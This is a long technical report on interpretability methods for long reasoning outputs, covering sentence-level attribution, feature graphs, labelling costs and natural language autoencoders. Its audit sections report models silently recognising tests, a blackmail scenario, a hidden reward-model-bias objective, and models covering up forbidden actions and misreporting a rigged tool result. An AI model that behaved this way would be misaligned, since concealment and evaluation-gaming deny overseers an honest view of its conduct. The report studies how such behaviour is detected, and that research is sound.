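Most methods for following influence through generated text leave out features and use a single number for each pair of tokens or sentences. Walker and Ewetz call their version CAGE. It starts with a table $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the direct influence of an earlier piece of text $j$ on a generated piece $i$. CAGE sets negative values to zero, rescales each row to sum to 1, and adds up the influence along paths of every length:

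$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}, \qquad Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

This is the same sum that scores nodes when pruning a feature graph. For the pens problem, the rescaled table might look like this:

| | Question, first sentence | Question, second sentence | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Step 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

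The sentence about the boxes has no direct influence on step 3, but it has an indirect influence of 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.42 through steps 2 and 1. The sentence about selling pens has a total influence of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58.

The two totals sum to 1 because the rescaling always attributes each answer entirely to the prompt. This leaves no share for facts stored in the model or for randomness in sampling. Setting negative values to zero also removes any step that counted against the final answer. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative values and skipping the rescaling, but in their examples the values grew uncontrollably and changed sign from step to step.

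The amount of computation depends on how the program fills the table. One method replaces each sentence in turn with end-of-sequence tokens and measures how much the log-probability of the later text falls. If the program measures the effect on all later sentences in each pass, the example takes a minute or two, as it does with attention suppression. Other methods score every pair of tokens, and the program then averages those scores for each pair of sentences. Integrated gradients, one of these methods, averages gradients at several points between a blank input and the real one. With the 20 points that Walker and Ewetz used, the example would take 200,000 backward passes through the whole model, or most of a day at the theoretical speed.

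Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with a method that uses only direct influence from the prompt, testing five ways of filling the table. On school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they measured the percentage of relevant sentences that got a roughly equal share of the influence. For Qwen3-8B, CAGE raised this from 23.0% to 42.5% when the table was filled by removing sentences, but made almost no difference with integrated gradients (58.0% against 58.2%).

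Another test removed prompt sentences in order of influence and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE's order did better in all 120 comparisons, by 11–16% on average. However, the outputs were short. In one of the mathematics examples, the answer is the ninth generated sentence, while the example output in this report has 500 sentences.

### FlashTrace

FlashTrace, a method from Pan, Liu and colleagues' *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability: Efficient and Faithful Multi-Token Attribution for Reasoning LLMs*, avoids filling such a table by treating a long stretch of text as a single target. Pan and colleagues posted the first version in February 2026 and presented the work at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

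Pan and colleagues started from two problems with older methods. One is speed, since integrated gradients can take over 10 hours to explain an output of 5,000 tokens. The other is that these methods attribute influence to the model's own reasoning instead of to the input. In a pilot test, Qwen3-8B had to find several facts scattered through a text. Pan and colleagues ranked the input tokens by influence and measured what share of the relevant ones were in the top 10%. The share was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first, no better than a random ranking. The pilot used only one example, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

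FlashTrace measures how much a contribution $\mathbf{z}$ adds to a vector $\mathbf{y}$ inside the model:

$$\text{proximity}(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{y}) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert_1 - \lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{z} \rVert_1\big)$$

The size $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $\mathbf{y} = (3, 1)$ and $\mathbf{z} = (2, 0)$, removing $\mathbf{z}$ reduces the size of $\mathbf{y}$ from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. A contribution that points against $\mathbf{y}$ scores zero.

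An attention head adds $\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$ to token $i$ from each earlier token $j$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is a vector that depends only on token $j$. FlashTrace takes the sum of the vectors in a span $S$ as its target. The contribution of token $j$ to the whole span is then

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{v}_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

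The program can first add up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and then multiply the long vector only once. For a target of $M$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens, this reduces the number of vector operations from $M \times N$ to $N$.

Adding up the weights still takes $M \times N$ small additions, which Pan and colleagues consider negligible. They give the total work per layer as $N(M + D)$, where $D$ is the model's width, compared with $M \times N \times D$ for scoring each target token separately. In the example, $M$ is about 10,000 and $D$ is 4,096, so the additions make up most of the work, and the work no longer grows linearly with length. By this count, the total is still about 2,900 times smaller than with separate scoring.

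FlashTrace can save memory by recomputing the attention patterns one layer at a time instead of storing them. For Qwen3-4B and a text of 2,048 tokens, this reduced peak memory from 35 to 13 GiB but took 42% longer.

To get past the model's reasoning, FlashTrace works in hops. It first scores all earlier tokens by their influence on the answer. The scores of the reasoning tokens then become weights in a new target, the weighted sum of those tokens' vectors, and the program scores the text again. If $\mathbf{w}_I^{(k)}$ holds the scores of the input tokens after hop $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the share of influence that went to the reasoning, the final scores are

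$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{final}} = \mathbf{w}_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\,\mathbf{w}_I^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\,\mathbf{w}_I^{(2)} + \dots$$

Suppose 10% of the influence on the answer comes directly from the question and 90% from the reasoning. If 30% of the influence on that reasoning comes from the question, tracing the influence back one more hop raises the question's total to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%. The other 63% is still attributed to the reasoning.

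### What the tests of FlashTrace found

For a generated target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a machine with five 80 GB GPUs. The fastest older method in this test, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times, but the speed-up depends on the length of the target. When they explained answers to questions about a 4,096-token text, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7.

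The next table shows recovery rates on texts of about 1,024 tokens, with one extra hop. A random ranking would score 10%.

| Task | FlashTrace | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Find 2 facts in a long text | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Find 8 facts in a long text | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Follow a variable through 4 assignments | 75.5% | 25.3% |
| Follow a variable through 10 assignments | 51.4% | 17.3% |
| Combine facts from several paragraphs (HotpotQA) | 38.4% | 33.5% |

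FlashTrace's advantage is largest when the answer depends on a chain of earlier statements, which is the case most relevant to long reasoning. When there were eight separate facts to find, no method did better than chance.

The extra hops are less clearly responsible for FlashTrace's improvement over IFR. On MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, Pan and colleagues deleted input tokens in order of influence and measured the output's average probability as they went, so a lower score is better. FlashTrace scored 0.127 with no extra hop, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three, while IFR scored 0.146. The improvement on these questions therefore seems to come from adding up the vectors in a span before scoring them. A second measure, which also checks the size of the scores, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop.

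An exact version that follows every reasoning token separately scored 0.116 on the same questions, so the shortcut loses some accuracy even on short reasoning. The exact version took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for the shortcut. Explaining only the last token of the output reduced the recovery rate on HotpotQA from 38.4% to 16.1%.

The latest version of the paper describes two kinds of failure. If the evidence is spread over many tokens that each contribute a little, FlashTrace gives each a low score and may not rank any of them highly. It can also assign too much influence to formatting and connecting words. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results in such cases as a rough guide to where the evidence is. They also mention that opposite vectors within a span could cancel, a weakness shared by span targets in feature graphs, but they saw no harm from it in their tests.

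Another limitation for an analyst investigating a mistake is that most of the tests used only outputs with correct answers. FlashTrace kept its lead on HotpotQA when Pan and colleagues also included incorrect answers, but they didn't report results for the incorrect answers alone.

### How far back to go

The finding that extra hops barely matter may not apply to longer chains. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) studies conversations in which a model uses tools over many turns. Its program finds the three earlier turns that most influenced a statement, then does the same for each of those turns that the model wrote. It stops at messages from the user or the system. When it reaches a tool's output, it continues from the turn in which the model called the tool.

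On customer-service conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based scoring methods. The results kept improving up to about eight hops on these conversations and about four on a second set, close to the average lengths of the longest chains in each set (6.9 and 3.6 links). Language models wrote most of the reference answers, with some checking by people.

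The recursive version took only three to four times as long as a single search, because many paths soon reached a user message and the program never explained the same turn twice. Without these limits, following three sources at each of eight hops could take thousands of searches.

*Tokengeist* treats each turn as one unit, so the whole example output would be a single node. Tang and colleagues leave recursion within a turn to future work, partly because it would produce many more nodes whose scores are hard to compare.

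*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) avoids choosing a number of hops. Its method, VTRACE, was designed for models that reason about images, and sums paths of all lengths between tokens, much as CAGE does. It then scores each token $r$ by

$$u_r = (1 + \text{In}_r) \times \text{Out}_r$$

where $\text{In}_r$ is the total influence that reaches the token and $\text{Out}_r$ is the total influence it has on the chosen output. A token that passes on influence from many earlier ones therefore ranks highly, which is useful when looking for the intermediate steps of a long argument.

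### Pruning attention with Stream

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) reduces the attention patterns themselves. It divides the text into blocks, typically of 32 tokens, and finds the $k$ earlier blocks that each block attends to most strongly in each head. It narrows the search by halves instead of comparing every pair of blocks, so time grows as $T \log T$ for a text of $T$ tokens and memory grows linearly. It then looks for the smallest $k$ with which the model still generates the same next two tokens.

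Rosser and colleagues removed 97–99% of the attention links in reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, generated by a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The sparse patterns took up 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full ones, and blocks that received unusually high attention from later text were still visible in them.

The example output has 313 blocks of 32 tokens, or about 49,000 allowed pairs in each head. If 1–3% of these pairs remained, each block would attend to between two and five blocks on average. The 1,152 heads together would have at least half a million links, too many to read one by one.

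Matching two tokens is also a weak test for a long output, because the links that matter for those tokens may differ from the ones that mattered for a digit thousands of tokens earlier. In a separate test, a small model had to retrieve a fact from a long text, and stronger pruning made it fail on texts above 8,000 tokens, mainly when the fact was near the end. A fixed $k$ removes a larger share of the links for later blocks, since more blocks precede them. Rosser and colleagues suggest varying $k$ with position. They make no causal claims, and their method leaves out the MLPs and the residual stream.

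Stream is therefore best suited to finding heads and passages worth examining in texts whose full attention patterns wouldn't fit in memory. CAGE and FlashTrace show more directly which passage led to a later one.

### Combining sentence influence with feature graphs

None of these methods identifies features. They might show that sentence 100 influenced the answer in sentence 450, but not whether the model used a number in sentence 100, the choice of method there or the doubt about an earlier result. Pan and colleagues suggest using FlashTrace to find the important input, then analysing features only there. The same two steps work for the model's own reasoning.

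Suppose the example output gives a wrong answer at token 9,000, and the analyst doesn't yet know about the slip at token 2,000. A combined procedure would have five steps:

1. Remove each sentence once and record how much the log-probability of every later sentence falls.
2. Convert the results into shares, add up the paths with CAGE's formula, and rank the sentences by their total influence on the answer.
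3. Keep the top five sentences and rerun the model from each, with and without the sentence, to check that it matters.
4. Choose one token in each of the five, such as the first digit of a result, plus the answer token. Build a feature graph for each of the six, with the sampled token as the target.
5. Join the graphs. If one graph's input includes a token that another graph explains, link that token's embedding node to the matching output node and note the token's probability.

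The links in step 5 show where one explanation continues in another. Unlike the edges within a graph, they aren't linear effects, so the analyst shouldn't multiply influence scores across them.

| Stage | Work | Time in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each sentence | 500 forward passes, 2.5 million tokens | 1–2 minutes |
| Adding up the paths | one 500 × 500 matrix | under a second |
| Rerunning from five sentences, 200 times each | about 5 million generated tokens | 40 minutes |
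| Six graphs with 7,500 nodes each | 45,000 backward passes | up to 24 minutes |
| For comparison, the complete graph | 23 million backward passes | 80 hours |

The six graphs need about 500 times fewer backward passes than the complete graph. If the software ran 30 times slower than the theoretical speed, computing the six graphs would take up to 12 hours.

Other methods can replace sentence removal. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also needs forward passes in proportion to the number of sentences, and it uses only the model's inputs and output probabilities. Its results predicted the model's behaviour better than competing methods did on five datasets and four reasoning models. FlashTrace would be faster for a single answer, because it needs one pass for the answer and one for each extra hop. However, its tests scored only how well it ranked input tokens, and the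 procedure needs a ranking of the reasoning sentences.

The first stage can also reduce the memory the graphs need. If the program keeps separate edges only for features in ten influential sentences, there are 460,800 possible sources instead of 23 million, and 7,500 rows of edges take 7 GB instead of 346 GB. The rest of the input goes into a single node, as in a graph with a window. Keeping fewer edges doesn't shorten the backward passes, because a direct effect can travel through tokens between the source and the target.

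### How the first stage can hide the cause

If the first stage ranks the sentence containing the error too low, the analyst may get six clear and accurate graphs of how the model carried the wrong number forward, but no graph of how the error arose.

Repetition in long outputs is likely to hide a sentence's influence when only that sentence is removed. If the model restates the wrong number from sentence 100 in sentences 150, 220 and 400, removing sentence 100 alone may hardly affect the later text. Tracing back through the copies should still lead to sentence 100, since sentence 150 could only have copied the number from there. But the program loses the path if it keeps only the strongest few links at each hop and drops one that the path needs. If it keeps the right link 90% of the time, a chain of four links survives 66% of the time and a chain of eight only 43%. Adding up all the paths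 before choosing sentences is therefore better, and it takes almost no time for 500 sentences.

Other causes may never get a high score. A sentence that made the model abandon a correct approach may have a negative influence on later text, and CAGE sets negative values to zero. FlashTrace ranks spread-out evidence poorly, such as an assumption that slightly affects every later step.

If the graphs include sources from the whole text, they can partly check the first stage's choice of sentences. When the answer's graph attributes a lot of influence to a token in a sentence the first stage left out, the analyst can add a graph for that token. If the sources came from only ten sentences, the analyst would see a large contribution from the rest of the input but not where it came from. Either way, the graphs can't reveal a cause that acted only through an intermediate token for which nobody built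 a graph.

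## The human time needed to label and read the results

Six feature graphs take at most 12 hours of GPU time, but someone then has to read them, and each may have tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated a few hours of human effort per graph for prompts of tens of words. It added that handling the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning would take better methods and perhaps AI help to make sense of the results. An estimate on a Neuronpedia podcast was about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst.

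Reading one graph for every sentence of the example output, at two hours each, would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Reading six graphs would take 12 hours. At the success rate of about one in four that Lindsey and colleagues estimate, each useful graph would take an average of eight hours of reading. The chance that at least one of the six is useful would be 82%, but the chance that all six are would be about 1 in 4,000. The success rate for long outputs may well be lower.

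The work consists of labelling features, grouping them into supernodes, finding the main paths and writing an account of what the model did. Researchers have automated some of these tasks much more than others.

### Labelling features

To label a feature, an analyst looks at the passages that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found labelling easiest for features that respond to particular words, mostly in early layers, and for features that promote particular words, mostly in late layers. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take longer. At one minute per feature, a graph with 300 features would take five hours, so an analyst who finishes in two hours has probably labelled only some of them. Even imperfect labels were enough to reveal a lot of structure.

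A language model can write a label from the same passages for about a fifth of a cent. This assumes that it reads 2,000 tokens of passages and instructions and writes a 30-token label, at illustrative prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

| Features to label in the example | Number of labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six graphs of 300 features | up to 1,800 | $4 |
| One graph for each sentence | up to 150,000 | $320 |
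| The whole dictionary | 4.7 million | $10,000 |

A program also has to find the passages where each feature is active. Running the model and dictionary over 100 million tokens takes a little over three H100-hours at the theoretical speed, and gives about 100 examples of a feature active at one token in a million. This search is needed only once per dictionary, and someone may have done it already. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million community explanations, along with 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

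Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels, but generally found human ones more reliable. Several things can go wrong:

- The passages that activate a feature most may not resemble the text under study. Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations often have several unrelated meanings, so a label based on strong ones may not fit a weak one.
- Short passages can't show what a feature responds to if the relevant text is thousands of tokens earlier.
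- A label can be correct but miss the feature's role. In a prompt that asked for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to different uses of "digital", but all that mattered was that the word starts with D.

Labeling errors accumulate along a path. If 90% of labels are right, all the labels on a five-feature path are right only 59% of the time.

One way to check a label is to give a model the label and 20 passages, half of which activate the feature, and ask it to pick out that half. This takes perhaps 1,000 tokens, which raises the price of the label by about half. The result depends on how the other ten passages are chosen. If they are random, "numbers" will look like a good label for a feature that is active only when a sum involves carrying a digit. Passages about sums without carrying would expose the mistake.

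Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in four ways, which they call detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis. Tests like these replace much of the human checking, but a person should still look at a sample. Reviewing 100 descriptions at two minutes each takes over three hours. If 80 are right, the estimated accuracy for the whole set is 80%, give or take 8 percentage points.

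### Grouping features automatically

Grouping is harder to automate because the right groups depend on the prompt. The three "digital" features belong together in the acronym example, but the differences between them might matter for another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, and found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed.

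*ADAG*, the system that builds graphs of neurons, groups them by what they do on a set of related prompts. For each neuron and prompt, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. If two neurons have a similarity of $a$ in their inputs and $c$ in their outputs, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity on that prompt is

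$$S = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

Neurons therefore have to match in both respects. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. The program averages $S$ over the prompts where both neurons appear, and divides the neurons into the number of groups the analyst chooses. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 14.4% for *k*-means, a standard clustering method.

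A language model then describes each group twice, once for its inputs and once for its outputs. A second model sees only the description and predicts the group's scores on the prompts. The correlation between the predicted and actual scores shows how good the description is.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas prompt. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For outputs, it was 0.81 for the language model and 0.65 for the expert. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because the program used the same score to pick the best of its 20 attempts. The language model was also clearly worse than the expert on the inputs of the important "say Austin" group (0.44 against 0.67).

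On the Dallas prompt, intervention results mostly matched the automatic labels. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medical advice. The user has five pills left over, can't remember which to take and is in a hurry, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all. *ADAG* built graphs for 150 variants of this prompt and divided the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then switched off or doubled some of the groups on the original prompt and had a language model judge 50 answers for each setting. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

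| Automatic label of the group | Harmful answers, group switched off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group, "safety redirect", has only 13 neurons, and switching it off triples the rate of harmful advice. The second group responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint about earlier advice, a detail that a person reading the prompt could easily overlook.

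The last two labels are misleading. A reader would expect switching off "medication safety deflection" to increase harmful advice and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" to reduce it, but the opposite happened in both cases. The third label doesn't seem to describe its group's role either, since Arora and colleagues think those neurons help the model follow instructions in general. A description can match the prompts well and still be wrong about what a group does, so the important groups need an intervention test.

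On a long output, such tests take a noticeable amount of computing but little human time. Testing 20 groups at two settings, with 50 continuations of 5,000 tokens for each group at each setting, requires generating 10 million tokens. This takes about 80 minutes on an H100 at the speed estimated for resampling.

A bigger obstacle is that *ADAG* determines a group's role by comparing many similar prompts, and an analyst with one long output has only one prompt. The analyst could create variants by rewording earlier sentences, but each variant needs its own graph.

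### Probe prompting

Another way to find out what a feature does is to test it on new text. In probe prompting, a language model lists the concepts in the original prompt, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", and a person approves the list. A program then puts each concept into short sentences like "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and records where each feature is most active. A feature that usually peaks on "Dallas" is named "Dallas", while one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". Features with the same name form a group.

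Probe prompting can correct bad labels. One feature in the Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B had the automatic label "AssemblyCulture", but probe prompting linked it to Texas. The passages that activated it most strongly included a Texas government document that mentions Austin.

The evidence so far comes from a few short factual prompts. On five of them, the selected features carried an average of 54% of the influence from input to output, compared with 70% for all the features in the graph. These figures depend on which features the method selects, not how it groups them, so they are of little help in judging whether the groups are right. Replacing one city with another left 64% of the features in place, but many of the late-layer ones changed. English probes failed completely on a French version of a prompt.

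The method's developer has low confidence that it would work on long reasoning. One likely problem is that a derivation creates its own concepts, such as "the total from step 40". These mean nothing outside the text that defines them, so they can't go into a short probe sentence.

### Finding the paths and writing the account

Influence scores rank nodes and edges automatically, and *ADAG* shows only the 50 strongest links between its groups. The analyst still has to decide which links form an explanation. Anthropic's researchers do this in an interactive viewer, where they can click through a feature's connections and group features into supernodes. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the viewer is fairly complex and takes time to learn. Anthropic (2025) announced a similar viewer on Neuronpedia in May.

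Long outputs would need a different layout. On a screen 2,000 pixels wide, giving each token of the example output its own column would put five tokens in each pixel. One column per sentence would allow four pixels per column, which is enough for an overview where the analyst opens one sentence at a time. A list of the strongest links between sentences may be more useful than any picture of the whole graph.

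Writing an explanation of the whole computation is the last task and the least automated. *ADAG* uses a language model to condense the two descriptions of each group into a short label, but its tests don't score an explanation of the whole computation. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as highly distilled and subjective, so it isn't obvious what an automatic explanation should match.

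An AI agent could in principle do all four tasks. There is some evidence that agents can investigate a model using its features, but it doesn't cover reading attribution graphs. An agent could easily write a plausible story around a graph and then adjust the labels to fit. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this by settling on their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, and an agent should have to do the same.

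### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that skips labels and graphs. The paper says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs have taught researchers a great deal, but that their outputs still need interpreting. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead produces a few paragraphs of text about the activation vector at one token and layer.

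Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation $\mathbf{h}$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the error

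$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(\mathbf{h})) \rVert^2$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

The reconstruction error doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. To get the verbalizer to write plain English, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short texts. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

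There is little sign that the two copies developed a private code, because paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

Training an NLA takes more compute than training a sparse dictionary on a single layer of a similarly sized model. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, and the resulting NLA covers one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for several open models, so many analysts won't need to train their own.

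### The cost of descriptions and the choice of positions

Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of the example output at one layer would produce 5 million tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the multiplications take under three minutes at the theoretical speed, though generating text is usually slower. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work with much larger models, consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

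A person takes far longer to read a small model's output than the model takes to generate it. A 500-token description is about 375 words, which takes a minute and a half to read at 250 words per minute.

| What a person reads | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A graph for every sentence | 500 | 1,000 hours |
| Graphs for six chosen tokens | 6 | 12 hours |
| A description of every token | 10,000 | 250 hours |
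| A description of one token per sentence | 500 | 12.5 hours |
| Descriptions of 50 random tokens | 50 | 75 minutes |

A language model can do much of this reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to judge whether descriptions mentioned being in a test, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Writing the judge's instructions took some effort, because a description of an exam question can resemble a description of a test of the model.

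For those measurements, they described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. In one scenario, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, this method flagged fewer responses than reading the text did. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but only in a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If the suspicion were detectable at 20 of the example's 10,000 tokens, 50 random tokens would have a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

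Sampling more tokens only partly solves the problem. In the blackmail scenario, even descriptions of tokens right next to the open suspicion didn't mention it. More descriptions also produce more false alarms. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentions a test, the rule would flag 5% of innocent outputs with 50 descriptions and 39% with 500. The rule's threshold therefore has to change with the number of descriptions.

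### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It once replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". This led them to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language.

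In another case, the model had to use a tool for a calculation, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph confirmed this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question. For long outputs, it is sensible to start with the descriptions, because they help the analyst decide where to spend two hours on a graph.

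The audit also looked for signs that the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its response. These signs appeared in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the text never mentioned a test. Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions had such signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts generally reduced the signs. The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model represents being tested.

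In the most demanding trial, AI agents used the tools to investigate the bias-exploiting model that Lindsey and colleagues had studied. The agents had to discover that the model knew about the reward-model biases. Those with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the model's training data. Sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help, because they showed individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connects them.

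This result is limited evidence about long outputs because the agent usually found the evidence at the token that marks the start of the model's turn, so it didn't have to search through thousands of positions. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific habits. Describing several layers would multiply the compute and reading time.

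### How far to trust a description

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the descriptions' claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

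Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, which is a good reason not to spread the descriptions too thinly. With 500 descriptions, an analyst could cover one token in each of 500 sentences, which is better for noticing something, or ten consecutive tokens in each of 50 places, which is better for checking it.

These checks work only for claims about the text, because there is no reference against which to check claims about what the model was planning or suspecting. The verbalizer is a language model, so it may infer something that the activation doesn't contain.

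Editing a description gives some evidence about these claims. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model switched to "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

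Even an accurate description covers only what the model represents at one place. To find out which earlier sentence the information came from or how the model computed it, the analyst still needs measurements of sentence-level influence or an attribution graph.

Simpler readout tools leave less room for invention. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to turn an activation into a list of related words. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though they call this result preliminary. A list of words takes seconds to read, so it could help an analyst decide which tokens to describe in full.

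### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

The difficulty of reading complete explanations is part of a wider debate about what interpretability research should aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited the influence of Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

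A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts interact. It now puts more weight on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is working better. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

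Lindsey also gives reasons related to the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to such behaviour, and they can't spend six months reading graphs if they have to explain an incident soon.

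There are still good arguments for the older programme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders and probes are less able to invent things than a language model. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe it, so an auditor who relied only on descriptions could miss a trigger that mechanistic methods can detect.

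Cammarata argues that the outlook for mechanistic explanation is much better than most researchers think. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, was a standard example of a layer that seemed too tangled to understand. In later image models with better architectures, Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Researchers could therefore study a network's neurons directly, and AI agents could run experiments to test each explanation.

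If this works, computing would replace much of the analyst's time. testingthewaters notes that the large laboratories keep their models' architectures secret, so nobody outside them knows whether the techniques apply to those models, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. Understanding single neurons would solve only the labelling problem. For an output of 10,000 tokens, an agent would still have to work out which of the many active neurons mattered and how they acted together, and a person would need some way to check its answer.

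## Testing what an approximation has lost

People and AI agents usually explain a long output using a reduced version of the computation that leaves out some tokens, features or edges. An analyst can compare the reduced version with the full one on short texts, check whether the differences grow with length, and then test the explanation by intervening in the model on the long output. Interventions matter because there is no full graph to compare with at that length, and even a full graph can misrepresent the model.

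### Comparing reduced and full graphs

The analyst chooses a target token and builds two graphs with the same model and dictionary, one in full and one with the shortcut. For the example model and dictionary, the full graphs are manageable up to about 1,000 tokens:

| Tokens | Backward passes | Time in theory | Time if 30 times slower | Edges, without impossible ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 576,000 | 2 minutes | 55 minutes | 166 GB |
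| 500 | 1.2 million | 7 minutes | 4 hours | 660 GB |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 31 minutes | 15 hours | 2.7 TB |

The program doesn't have to store these edges if it only needs each feature's influence on the target. If it works backwards one layer at a time, each feature's influence is final by the time the program reaches that feature. The program can then compute the edges into the feature, use them to pass its influence back to its sources, and delete them.

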